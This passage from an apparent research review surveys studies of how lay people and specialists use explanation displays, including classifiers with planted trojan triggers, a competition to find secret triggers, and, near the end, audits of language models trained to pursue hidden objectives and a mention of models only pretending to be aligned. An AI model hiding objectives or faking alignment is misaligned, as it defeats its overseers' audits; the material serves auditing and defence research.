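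The evidence is still thin. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different analysis and explored these patterns afterwards. They confirmed with a statistical model that text was less persuasive to people with AI experience, but they did not test the separate figures for right and wrong advice. Each participant saw only four wrong suggestions and answered a yes-or-no question about experience with AI. Many people also paid little attention to the explanations. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed an instruction hidden in one of the explanations.

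*When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people who reported expert-level familiarity with AI trusted deliberately misleading explanations less (4.21 on average) than people who reported little or no familiarity (4.72).

However, the result can depend on how a study defines an AI background. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, adding written explanations to charts raised trust more among frequent users of everyday AI, but less among frequent users of tools for explaining AI. The second group already gave higher ratings without the text, which left less room for improvement on a five-point scale. Their experience is also questionable, since 59.4% of the crowdworkers claimed to use such tools at least once a week.

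## Image classifiers: lay and expert viewers, and planted faults

The robot study by Ehsan and colleagues collected only participants' impressions, so it could not show whether an AI background helps people reach right answers. Experiments on image classifiers can test this, because researchers can check answers by running the network. In one experiment, experts and lay participants did the same objective task with two display formats, and both groups did better with the same format. That is fairly strong evidence that a format ranking can transfer between lay people and experts, but the task needed little expertise. Other researchers have planted faults in image classifiers and asked people to find them. Those tasks are closer to an audit, but few of the participants were specialists.

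### Matching photographs to a unit

An image classifier contains thousands of units, each of which responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can learn what a unit responds to by looking at examples. They compared photographs that strongly activate the unit with synthetic images from feature visualization.

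In a standard trial, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate one unit and, on the other side of the screen, nine that have the opposite effect. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit strongly. Someone guessing would be right half the time. If the strong examples show round things and the others show angular things, for example, a plate is a better choice than a fence. Participants also rate their confidence and then learn the right answer.

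In the first experiment, ten participants judged 45 units from Inception V1, an older classifier that interpretability researchers have studied closely. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. The researchers had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the synthetic images.

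Photographs may have had an advantage because the two images viewers chose between were also photographs. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs can pick the tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to fur, snouts or something else. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network treats real images. They add that synthetic images are supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to, which should also have helped viewers choose.

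All ten of these participants were experts by the researchers' definition. In the second experiment, ten experts and 13 lay participants looked at the same images. The researchers also varied the number of examples. With nine strong and nine weak examples, participants were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. With one strong example and no weak ones, they were right 73% of the time with photographs and about 64% with synthetic images. Participants did better with photographs in all four arrangements tested.

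### What the comparison of experts and lay participants supports

Experts and lay participants did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = 0.44), though with groups this small they could still have differed in skill. For ranking formats, the more informative test is the interaction between expertise and the kind of image. This was not significant either (p = 0.53), but everyone completed 80 main trials with each kind of image, so the estimate is fairly precise. The published analysis gives F = 230.2 for the difference between photographs and synthetic images, and F = 0.4 for the interaction. With two groups and two formats, the size of the interaction relative to the average lead of photographs is

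2 × √(0.4 / 230.2) ≈ 0.08

The lead therefore differed between the groups by about 8% of its average size, with a 95% confidence interval extending to about 36%. For example, if photographs led by 15 points on average, the lead might have been 18 points in one group and 12 in the other, but was very unlikely to be zero in either. The experiment comes close to ruling out a ranking reversal for these two groups and this task. The studies of charts and text in earlier sections provided far less precise evidence.

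In the second experiment, where lay people and experts saw the same images, lay people showed no sign of a particular weakness with synthetic images. Comparing the two experiments could suggest otherwise. Accuracy with synthetic images was 82% in the first, where everyone was an expert, and 72% in the second, where more than half of the participants were lay people, while accuracy with photographs barely changed. But the second experiment also used different units, and the first had included nine that the researchers picked by hand because they looked interpretable.

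Participants counted as experts if they were familiar with convolutional networks, the type of network in the experiment, so the group was broad. Most also knew of feature visualization, and some had used it. When Borowski and colleagues split the experts by how well they knew the technique, some subgroups contained one person, and the trends conflicted. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with expertise in the first experiment and rose with it in the second. Computational neuroscientists, who might have known similar images from research on animal vision, did about as well as researchers in computer vision and machine learning. The sample may have included a few interpretability specialists, but far too few to support conclusions about them.

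The researchers also removed most of the need for technical knowledge. They told lay participants that the strong examples were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which new image would be another favourite. Participants said they looked for colours, edges, repeated patterns and small objects. Knowing how a convolutional network works does not help anyone see which of two photographs has the same stripes as the examples. Participants also got feedback after every trial, and lay participants in particular said it helped them learn new strategies. Any advantage experts had at the start could therefore have shrunk during the session.

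An auditor would have to do more with the same display. Some units respond to several unrelated things, for example. A specialist who suspected this might ask for more examples, or check whether the unit affects the classifier's output at all. Participants could do neither. The advantage of photographs probably transfers to specialists who want to predict what else will activate a unit, but may not transfer to those who want to find out what is wrong with a network.

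### Larger studies with crowdworkers

Borowski and colleagues suggested that future studies might not need selected experts and could use larger groups of lay people. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, recruiting workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They supported this choice by citing the lack of a significant difference between experts and lay participants. They first repeated the original comparison with some of the same units, and photographs again did better, so the ranking has held for experts in a laboratory and for crowdworkers online.

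Their main experiment used a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered a different part of each with a plain square. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' faces, covering the face should weaken its response more than covering the lawn. Participants therefore had to know which part of the picture matters, which is closer to knowing why the unit responds.

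On this task, photographs no longer worked better than other kinds of examples. The crowdworkers, 50 for each kind of display, were right 60% of the time without examples and 66% to 67% of the time with them, whether they saw photographs, synthetic images, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The ranking of formats can therefore change with the task even when the viewers are the same sort of people.

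The only experts in the 2021 experiment were its two first authors, who completed every condition to provide an upper limit on human performance. Their accuracy, too, was similar across displays. But two people who designed the task cannot represent specialists in general. *CRAFT* (2022), which presents a method for extracting visual concepts from classifiers, reports an experiment in which 73 people had to spot the image that did not belong with the others. According to the paper, the experts worked in machine learning and had responded to an announcement at the researchers' own laboratory or company. Besides having more expertise, colleagues may try harder than strangers.

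The largest study in this series had no expert group. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original matching task again and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowdworkers. About 76,000 of the responses passed every quality check. The workers judged 767 units from nine classifiers, and those who saw photographs were right about 80% of the time. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every classifier tested with both. The researchers made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers, a newer type of classifier, because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

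That figure comes from the standard trials, which were easy because participants chose between images from the extreme ends of a unit's range. For two of the classifiers, the researchers also ran trials with slightly less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to the level of guessing with synthetic images. An auditor needs to understand what a unit does on ordinary images as well as extreme ones, so the easy trials overstate how much these displays would help. Knowledge might also matter more when the match is less obvious, but the study could not test this because it had no expert group.

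Researchers rely on crowdworkers partly because such experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that judging all of the roughly 7,000 units in one of the smaller classifiers would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That is around 12 cents per response, far less than a specialist would charge.

### Deciding whether to sell a faulty classifier

The matching experiments had right answers but no faults to find. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several bugs in classifiers and asked 54 people to decide whether each classifier was fit to sell. They recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% of the participants reported experience with machine learning, which made the group much more technical than most crowdworker samples. They did not report results by experience, and because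 at most ten participants had none, comparing the two groups could not have shown much.

Participants imagined being quality testers at a company selling a program that identifies ten dog breeds. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the classifier's predicted breed and a saliency map shown as a heat map. They then rated whether the classifier was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

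One classifier was sound. The researchers reset the final layer of another to random values and trained a third on randomly assigned labels. In a fourth condition, they gave the sound classifier images of breeds that were not in its training data. They trained another classifier on photographs in which each breed always appeared in front of the same scene, such as a canyon for beagles or a blue sky for chihuahuas, so it could learn to recognise the scene instead of the dog.

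Participants firmly rejected the classifiers with a random layer or random labels, and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. Their reason was usually that the predicted breeds were wrong, and rarely the heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the labels. This was a sensible strategy, because a person who sees a pug labelled as a Saint Bernard can distrust the classifier without a heat map. The researchers acknowledge that people might use the maps more in a subject where they could not judge the labels themselves.

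Some faults also barely change a heat map. In a separate test without participants, the researchers swapped the labels of a tenth of the images used to train a classifier of birds and dogs. For a mislabelled image, the heat maps looked much the same as those from a classifier that had learned the correct label. If the display contains no evidence of a fault, a specialist looking at it has no advantage over a novice.

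To test the heat maps on misleading backgrounds, the researchers trained another classifier on birds that always appeared against the sky and dogs that always appeared against a bamboo forest. It labeled pictures of empty sky "bird" and pictures of empty forest "dog" with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to rely on the background, and the heat maps did highlight the background. In the experiment with people, the dogs appeared in front of their usual scenes, so the predicted breeds were presumably right and only the heat maps could reveal the fault.

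The researchers used three kinds of heat map. A gradient map shows how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities as the image gradually brightens from black. The table gives participants' average ratings of whether the classifier was ready to sell.

| Heat map | Sound classifier | Misleading backgrounds |
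|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, people rated the faulty classifier 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than the sound one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated the faulty one slightly higher. Compared with the other two maps, Integrated Gradients led to significantly higher ratings for the faulty classifier and significantly lower ratings for the sound one. The choice of heat map therefore seems to have mattered a great deal in the one condition where the labels didn't help, which the overall conclusion about labels obscures. But the maps show the results of different calculations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

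Some participants would have sold the faulty classifier even with the better maps. Most said that the map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but they rejected this classifier less firmly than the others. Similarly, the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey doubted a model because of scrambled charts but still considered it ready to deploy.

The 2020 tests assumed that someone already suspected the background. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that explanations are often effective for confirming a suspected false cue but seem to work poorly when nobody suspects the cue. Expertise could therefore matter even if experts are no better at reading a heat map, because an experienced auditor may think of more faults to check for. Experiments in which people rate a ready-made set of maps don't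 measure that.

### Twelve planted triggers

A more basic limitation of heat maps is that they can only explain images that someone already has. If a classifier fails whenever a fork appears, an auditor without pictures of forks will never see the failure. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) found that most heat maps did poorly even with the right images. They planted visual patches that made a classifier give a wrong label, then checked whether 16 kinds of heat map highlighted the patch. Only one kind consistently did better than a simple program that traces edges.

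They therefore turned to methods that generate or search for images likely to cause a certain wrong label. To compare these methods, they planted 12 faults, called trojans, in one classifier. Each trojan made the classifier give a particular wrong label when an image contained a trigger. Some triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji that made it label any image a "bullfrog". Others were visual styles, such as a jellybean texture that made it label a piggy bank a "ruler". The rest were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made it label a photograph a "cicada". The fork worked only about 31% of the time, while the patches worked at least 92%.

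People then saw ten images from one method for each trojan and tried to pick its trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. If the method had worked, the images for "cicada" would contain something like a fork. The researchers surveyed 1,000 people: 100 for each of the nine methods, and another 100 who saw the images from all nine together.

Most of these raters were probably lay people. Casper and colleagues describe them as contractors and do not report their technical background, and the report on a later competition calls them crowdworkers. The researchers chose triggers that members of the public would easily recognise, and did not test a group of specialists.

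Some methods worked considerably better than others. Two that use an image generator to make patches that fool the classifier were among the best. SNAFUE, which searches a large collection of real image patches for ones with the same effect, did about as well. One version of feature visualization was also near the top, but another, which differs in how the algorithm represents the image it is building, was near the bottom. It would therefore be misleading to say in general that feature visualization is good or bad for finding faults.

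The best single method helped people identify 49% of the triggers. Seeing all nine methods together worked slightly better than seeing any one of them, but the difference was not significant. None of the methods reliably revealed the styles.

With 100 raters per survey, the standard error for each trigger is at most five percentage points. The small number of triggers, only 12, adds a larger uncertainty. Each method did well on some triggers and badly on others in ways that were hard to predict, so a different set might have changed the methods' ranking. The multiple-choice format may also have inflated some methods' scores. The researchers suspect that TABOR, a method whose images were close to random noise, scored points because the noise happened to look more like the right answer than the other options.

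Recognising a fork in a distorted picture is a perceptual task, much like matching photographs to a unit, so the ranking might hold for specialists shown the same ten images. But specialists would seldom work that way. An auditor has no list of eight answers and doesn't know in advance which of the classifier's 1,000 labels is affected, but can generate more images, compare the classifier with a clean copy if there is one, or test a guess by adding a fork to a photograph.

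### Specialists and the secret triggers

A 2024 competition let specialists work in this freer way. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two challenges. In the first, entrants designed new displays for the same 12 triggers, and the organisers tested these on crowdworkers with the same multiple-choice questions. A revised image generator called RFLA-Gen2 beat the earlier record of 49%, but styles remained hard to identify.

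In the second challenge, entrants had to name four secret triggers, using any method. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which made the classifier label images as a lawn mower, a drum, a salmon and a punching bag. Five individuals or teams submitted guesses, each using a different tool.

| Tool | What it produces | Secret triggers found (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Generated image patches | 4 |
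| TextCAVs | Words | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Generated images | 3 |
| FEUD | Generated images with captions | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Patches from real images | 1 |

The entrants were right in 15 of 20 guesses without any options to choose from, whereas crowdworkers using the best method of 2023 were right about half the time with eight options. This gap cannot show how much expertise contributed, because the entrants also had their chosen tools, much more time and freedom to use any other evidence. Difficulty differed too, since the secret triggers were all ordinary objects, while the crowdworkers' average includes the styles that nobody could identify reliably.

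The two challenges also ranked the tools differently, though the evidence is not enough to establish a ranking reversal. SNAFUE was among the best methods for crowdworkers in 2023, but the entrant who used it in the competition found only one of the four secret triggers. TextCAVs came third in the competition, according to *TextCAVs* (2024), yet its developer found all four. RFLA-Gen2 did best with crowdworkers, and its user in the competition also found all four. Even the difference between finding one trigger and finding all four could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and each tool had a different user, so the users may have differed in skill.

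Casper and colleagues suggest that styles may be hard to identify because current techniques cannot show them clearly, or because crowdworkers cannot recognise them. A specialist who knows that classifiers are sensitive to texture might suspect a style when shown blotchy images, while a crowdworker looks for an object. The competition did not settle this, because none of the secret triggers was a style. The organisers recommended similar tests for language models, and researchers have since planted hidden objectives in such models for specialists to find.

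TextCAVs is the clearest example of how crowdworkers and specialists can evaluate different things under one name. The tool takes the name of a concept, such as "carrot", and estimates how strongly that concept pushes the classifier towards a given label. A program ranked concepts by how much more they influenced the altered classifier than a normal one, and showed the crowdworkers the top five. An expert can instead type in a guess, look at the result and try another. The crowdworkers' answers measured how informative a fixed list of five words was, and an auditor who can keep testing guesses may find the tool much more useful.

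## Displays of language model reasoning and internals

The newest display experiments show people the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, or the internal activity that produces each word. Researchers have tested both kinds of display on students and ordinary users, and have interviewed a few machine-learning practitioners, but none of these studies gave novices and interpretability specialists the same task. Several tasks were so easy that nearly everyone succeeded, which would have hidden any difference between the groups even if both had taken part.

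### Students with AI-written explanations

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that shows non-specialists the internals of OLMo-2, an open language model. One page has a heatmap of how strongly each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output. Another compares the prompt with function vectors, which are averages of the model's internal activity over prompts of one kind, such as requests for a capital city. A circuit page draws a graph of features, like the one for the Dallas prompt. Beside the charts, a second AI model describes them in plain language.

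For the prompt "The capital of France is", the heatmap highlights "France", and the function vectors place the prompt near other questions about capitals. The graph starts with features for grammar and countries and ends with features for geographical knowledge.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the application for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Those classed as novices with language models averaged 95%, intermediates 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus suggest that the system made comprehension easier across experience levels.

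A correlation can be large and still not reach significance in a group of 18. The usual way to find the range of values compatible with the data is to transform the correlation, add a margin of error and transform it back:

z = artanh(0.30) ≈ 0.31

standard error ≈ 1 / √(18 − 3) ≈ 0.26

95% interval for z ≈ 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.26, or −0.20 to 0.82

Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. The true correlation between experience and comprehension could therefore be slightly negative, zero, or strong enough that experience accounts for nearly half the variation in scores. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would detect it only about 22% of the time. An observed correlation of 0.30 among 44 students would have been significant.

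The scores were also close to the maximum. Even if all 18 students had done only as well as the novices, they would have made about eight mistakes in 162 answers. This is a ceiling effect, in which a test is too easy to show differences that would appear on a harder one. A student who can barely follow the circuit graph and a specialist who would notice a missing feature may both get nine out of nine.

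A ceiling effect can also make a display seem to help one group more than another. Suppose a display triples everyone's odds of answering correctly. Novices who would have scored 60% without it now score 82%, a gain of 22 points, while experts who would have scored 95% now score 98%, a gain of only 3. On a test hard enough for experts to start at 60%, they would gain 22 points too.

Eidt and Feldhus would have needed a group that saw the charts without the AI-written text to show that the text narrowed the gap between novices and experts. If novices had scored 60% and experts 95% in that group, the text would have narrowed the gap, but if they had scored 94% and 99%, there would have been hardly any gap to narrow. The text also stated the main result of each chart, so some students may have answered from the text alone. Participants also often relied on the facilitator for context.

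The text was not always right either. A checking system confirmed 87% to 100% of its factual claims, depending on the chart, with the lowest rate for one of the heatmaps. When a program could not check a claim against numbers, the model that wrote the text judged it. In one published example, the model accepted that high activation suggests strong confidence in the output, on the grounds that late layers generally combine information. An auditor needs to know when a model departs from such general principles, and a checker that relies on them may miss those departures.

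Students rated the heatmap lowest for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5, and gave the three-dimensional plot of function vectors the highest possible median for clarity. The main circuit graph overwhelmed some students, but students praised a smaller view that isolates the connections of one feature. These responses reflect preferences. Average comprehension scores were 95% or more, which left little room for differences between pages. The "experts" in this sample were undergraduates with more experience of language models, so the study doesn't show whether interpretability specialists would also find the heatmap hard to use.

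### Planted errors in written reasoning

Finding a mistake is closer to an auditor's work than answering questions about a chart is. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in traces, or written records of reasoning, from OpenAI's GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. A trace may not describe how the model actually reached its answer. The researchers did not assume that it does, and tested only whether people could check the reasoning.

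The researchers compared six formats. Three were a direct answer, plain step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over several attempts. The other three were Plan-and-Solve, which sets out a plan before carrying it out, Least-to-Most, which splits the problem into smaller questions, and Buffer of Thoughts, which fills in a template taken from earlier solutions. The researchers kept 27 problems in arithmetic, factual knowledge and logic that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then put one wrong calculation or false premise into each of 42 traces.

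For the error task, each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without. They could name the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they could not tell. The last answer counted as noticing an error. The "right step" column includes only people who named a step in a faulty trace.

| Format | Most helpful overall (votes) | False alarms | Noticed the error | Right step |
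|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 2 of 26 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 13 of 104 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 13 | 5 of 26 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 |
| Least-to-Most | 11 | 5 of 24 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 7 | 4 of 23 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions but check plain steps better. The evidence is strongest for the contrast between plain steps and plans. Nearly everyone who named a step in a plain trace chose the right one, compared with little more than half for Plan-and-Solve. If we treat the answers as independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004).

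The case against decomposition is weaker. People located errors almost as well with Least-to-Most as with plain steps, making two mistakes with the former and one with the latter. The researchers stress that Least-to-Most's false-alarm rate was 2.7 times as high, but this compares five false alarms with two (p ≈ 0.24). Participants were also roughly right about which formats helped. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose Least-to-Most and 10 chose plain steps, the two formats in which people located errors best.

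Participants noticed that something was wrong 92% to 96% of the time in every format, which is near the ceiling. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, so participants could check every step. An auditor with a trace of several hundred steps has to choose which parts to check, and a plan might help with that even if it makes a single error harder to locate.

The results also depend on which errors the researchers planted. They put errors into only six plain traces, all from arithmetic and logic problems, but into nine traces each for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, including three each from factual questions. With so few traces, a few unusually obvious or obscure errors could change the ranking. None of the 12 people who located the error in a plan correctly named its type, compared with 10 of the 21 who located one in a plain trace. This difference may have more to do with the wording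 of those particular errors than with plans in general.

Lim and colleagues recruited participants in courses taught by the principal investigator, requiring only that they be adults comfortable reading English. They surveyed participants about programming and how well they understood chatbots, but used the answers only as background information and did not split the results by them. Splitting the sample in half would leave about 11 people per group for the task of locating errors in plain traces, which only one person got wrong. With this data, the researchers could detect a very large effect of expertise but not a moderate one.

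Other experiments on reasoning do not consistently favour plain text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants rated an interactive graph as more helpful than ordinary step-by-step text for understanding solutions to mathematics problems and finding errors. These were ratings, and Lim and colleagues' participants also liked structured formats. The graph reorganised the reasoning for readers, whereas Lim and colleagues produced their formats with different prompts, so the formats also differed in wording and content. *Graphionale* (2026) is better designed to isolate the effect of format, because its graph and text contain the same information from one map of the argument.

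*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) consulted nine experienced users about how they look for errors in traces. The nine rated their familiarity with reasoning models at 6.7 out of 7 on average, but a person can use such a model every day without training in how it works.

### Ordinary users shown a model's internal activity

A display of a model's internal activity could warn people about behaviour that they can't yet see in its replies. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people recruited through Prolific wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. About half then saw a prediction of the chatbot's personality traits, based on the internal activity that their instructions produced. The rest saw only definitions of the traits.

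To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it gave empathetic answers and while it gave cold ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, v, in the space of possible activity. If a is the activity at the end of the user's instructions, then

trait score = (a · v) / ‖v‖

The empathy score is how far the model's activity lies in the empathetic direction. A sunburst chart displayed the scores as a ring of wedges, one for each trait, with longer wedges for stronger traits.

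People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. The chart made no significant difference to how often they revised their instructions, to the personality of the final chatbot or to their confidence in predicting its behaviour. But they trusted the chatbot more than people who didn't see the chart, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (p = 0.042). The chatbots in the two groups had similar trait scores, so the chart gave little reason for the extra trust.

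Even the rise in trust is uncertain. The group that saw the chart already reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust during the session did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The researchers also compared the groups on nine other questionnaire measures without correcting for the number of tests. The result resembles the data scientists' enthusiasm for clear charts in the sessions Kaur and colleagues observed, but it is weak evidence by itself.

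*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a more favourable result. Its 246 participants, recruited from Prolific, talked to a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated it on six traits. One group saw no chart, another saw a sunburst chart that stayed fixed, and a third saw a sunburst chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and alerts for large swings. The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the average of the internal scores over the conversation.

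People with either chart estimated the scores more accurately than people without one (d = −0.36, where d is the difference in average error divided by the spread of individual errors). They were more accurate with the changing chart than with the fixed one (d = −0.32), although they found the fixed chart clearer. The benefit appeared mostly with a chatbot instructed to play roles, whose scores varied more than those of an ordinary assistant. The changing chart also supplied more information, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of display format.

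The chart displayed the same scores that the researchers used to mark the answers. Karny and colleagues reply that participants could not simply copy the scores, because they had to judge the whole conversation. Still, a participant who believes the chart will get better marks than one who doubts it, whether or not the scores describe the chatbot's behaviour correctly.

For example, one participant read the replies, found the chatbot very kind and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal score for empathy was negative on every turn, so the rating counted as a large error. If the score reflected coldness behind friendly words, the participant missed something that an auditor would want to know. If the score was wrong, the participant was right to ignore it.

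The researchers validated the scores, which closely tracked how strongly a set of artificial instructions called for each trait (R² of at least 0.90). But they did not compare the scores with independent judgements of the replies in participants' conversations. Planting a mechanism, for example by training the model to flatter its users on certain subjects, would have provided an answer that did not depend on the chart.

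Karny and colleagues also found that people who saw no chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot (p = 0.046), while people who saw one did not. They infer that the charts reduced overconfidence. But like Delarue and colleagues, they report results for each group separately, which doesn't show that the groups differed. Neither of the two experiments reports participants' technical background, so we can't tell whether programmers responded differently from everyone else.

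### People who could change the model

Activation steering lets people test an explanation of a model, rather than only read it, by changing the strength of internal components and seeing how the output responds. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers while they used steering on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven had never used steering before, and their experience with explanation methods ranged from none to extensive.

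The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that specialists have also used to audit language models, to divide CLIP's activity into components. A table listed the components by their influence on the prediction, with example images and short descriptions. Each component had a slider for a value m between −1 and 1, which changed its activation a to

a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting m to −1 switches the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles its activation.

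Participants investigated two faults. In one, words written over a picture made CLIP misidentify the object. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status. For each fault, participants first looked at the table without the sliders, then used the sliders to try to correct the prediction.

Before using the sliders, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible and fitted the prediction. Afterwards, six of the eight based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes. One of them had first trusted the explanations because they matched the picture, and later valued being able to check a hypothesis directly. Three participants also wanted outside evidence, such as performance on a full test set. Without being asked, five pointed out limits to what their own tests had shown.

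This is a more careful kind of trust than the data scientists showed when they approved a model because its charts made sense. But the sliders always came second, so familiarity with the task may explain part of the change. The interviewers also asked about trust after people had spent several minutes watching the model respond, so those responses were an obvious thing to mention.

All eight participants corrected both faults, which Labarta and colleagues acknowledge is another ceiling effect. The causes were visible in the pictures, and one participant asked for a case they could not have solved without the tool. Another corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising what was wrong or which component was responsible. If a study counted only corrected predictions, this would be a success, but an auditor in the same position would have no diagnosis to report. Only one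 of the eight understood how the slider changed the activation.

Novices can also carry out this kind of test if the interface is simple enough. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a tool for people without a research background. It uses the logit lens, which translates a language model's activity partway through its computation into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The user can drag a cell of activity from one prompt into another. For example, moving a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum changes the predicted city from Rome to Paris.

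Before designing the tool, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens with the heatmap researchers normally use. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants struggled to connect this one with the model. Of the ten participants who completed the workshop, nine still found signs of behaviour that might be worth investigating, but they had trouble turning a single observation into a general test. Several asked, without prompting, for a way to check whether the model used what the heatmap showed.

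The researchers also describe how readers can interpret the same result differently. If a transplanted cell leaves the prediction unchanged, a specialist learns that the relevant information is probably somewhere else and revises the experiment. A learner can't tell whether the information is somewhere else, the prompt was badly chosen, or the tool is broken. Expertise could therefore change how useful a display is, even when both people read it correctly.

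Lincroft and colleagues then randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. The comparison of the two groups' knowledge afterwards was inconclusive. PatchLens users reported lower mental demand, and 21 of 32 wrote and ran their own prompts, compared with one of 29 in the other group. The tools taught different material, so the study does not compare two displays of the same information. It also does not show whether specialists would do better with the new grid than with the heatmap they already know.

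### Comparing the separate samples

Ordinary users reported more trust in a chatbot after seeing a sunburst chart that did not help them predict what it would do, while most practitioners based their trust on what a model did when they changed it. Expertise may not explain this difference, because the ordinary users could not change the internal activity directly. They also rated how much they trusted a chatbot, while the practitioners explained why they trusted an explanation. Ordinary users might have reasoned as the practitioners did if they had been given a slider to change that activity, and practitioners might have found the chart reassuring if it were all they had.

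The philosophy students make the first possibility more plausible, since they wanted to intervene although none had a background in machine-learning research. A participant in the larger chatbot experiment who saw the fixed chart also supports it. The chart indicated mild empathy, but this person found the replies robotic and uncaring and rated the chatbot accordingly, which matched the later internal scores. Evidently, people who are not practitioners also judge models by their behaviour.

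Standardising the effects does not make the samples comparable either. The d of −0.32 for the changing chart depends both on how much the chart reduced errors and on how much individual errors varied. If specialists' errors varied half as much, the same reduction would give a d of −0.64, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that the chart helps specialists twice as much.

Separate samples can still disprove sweeping claims. The philosophy students show that people without machine-learning training can get some use out of a specialist technique, and the steering interviews show that practitioners can use an unfamiliar one in a session of about 40 minutes. Random assignment of displays, as in the two chatbot experiments, also lets researchers estimate a display's effect on the kind of people they recruited. But none of these experiments measured the effect of the same change of format on specialists,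 so the interaction between format and expertise can't be calculated.

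## Specialists auditing a language model with a planted objective

Some audit exercises recruit the kind of specialists missing from those experiments. Researchers train a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then ask auditors to identify it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, one researcher succeeded in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, while another team with the same tools needed 31 hours of work. The exercise shows how hard it is to separate a tool's contribution from that of the person using it. It can't show which display format suits specialists, because nobody varied the format.

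### Who audits frontier models

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this is roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. One of Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026), is enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned.

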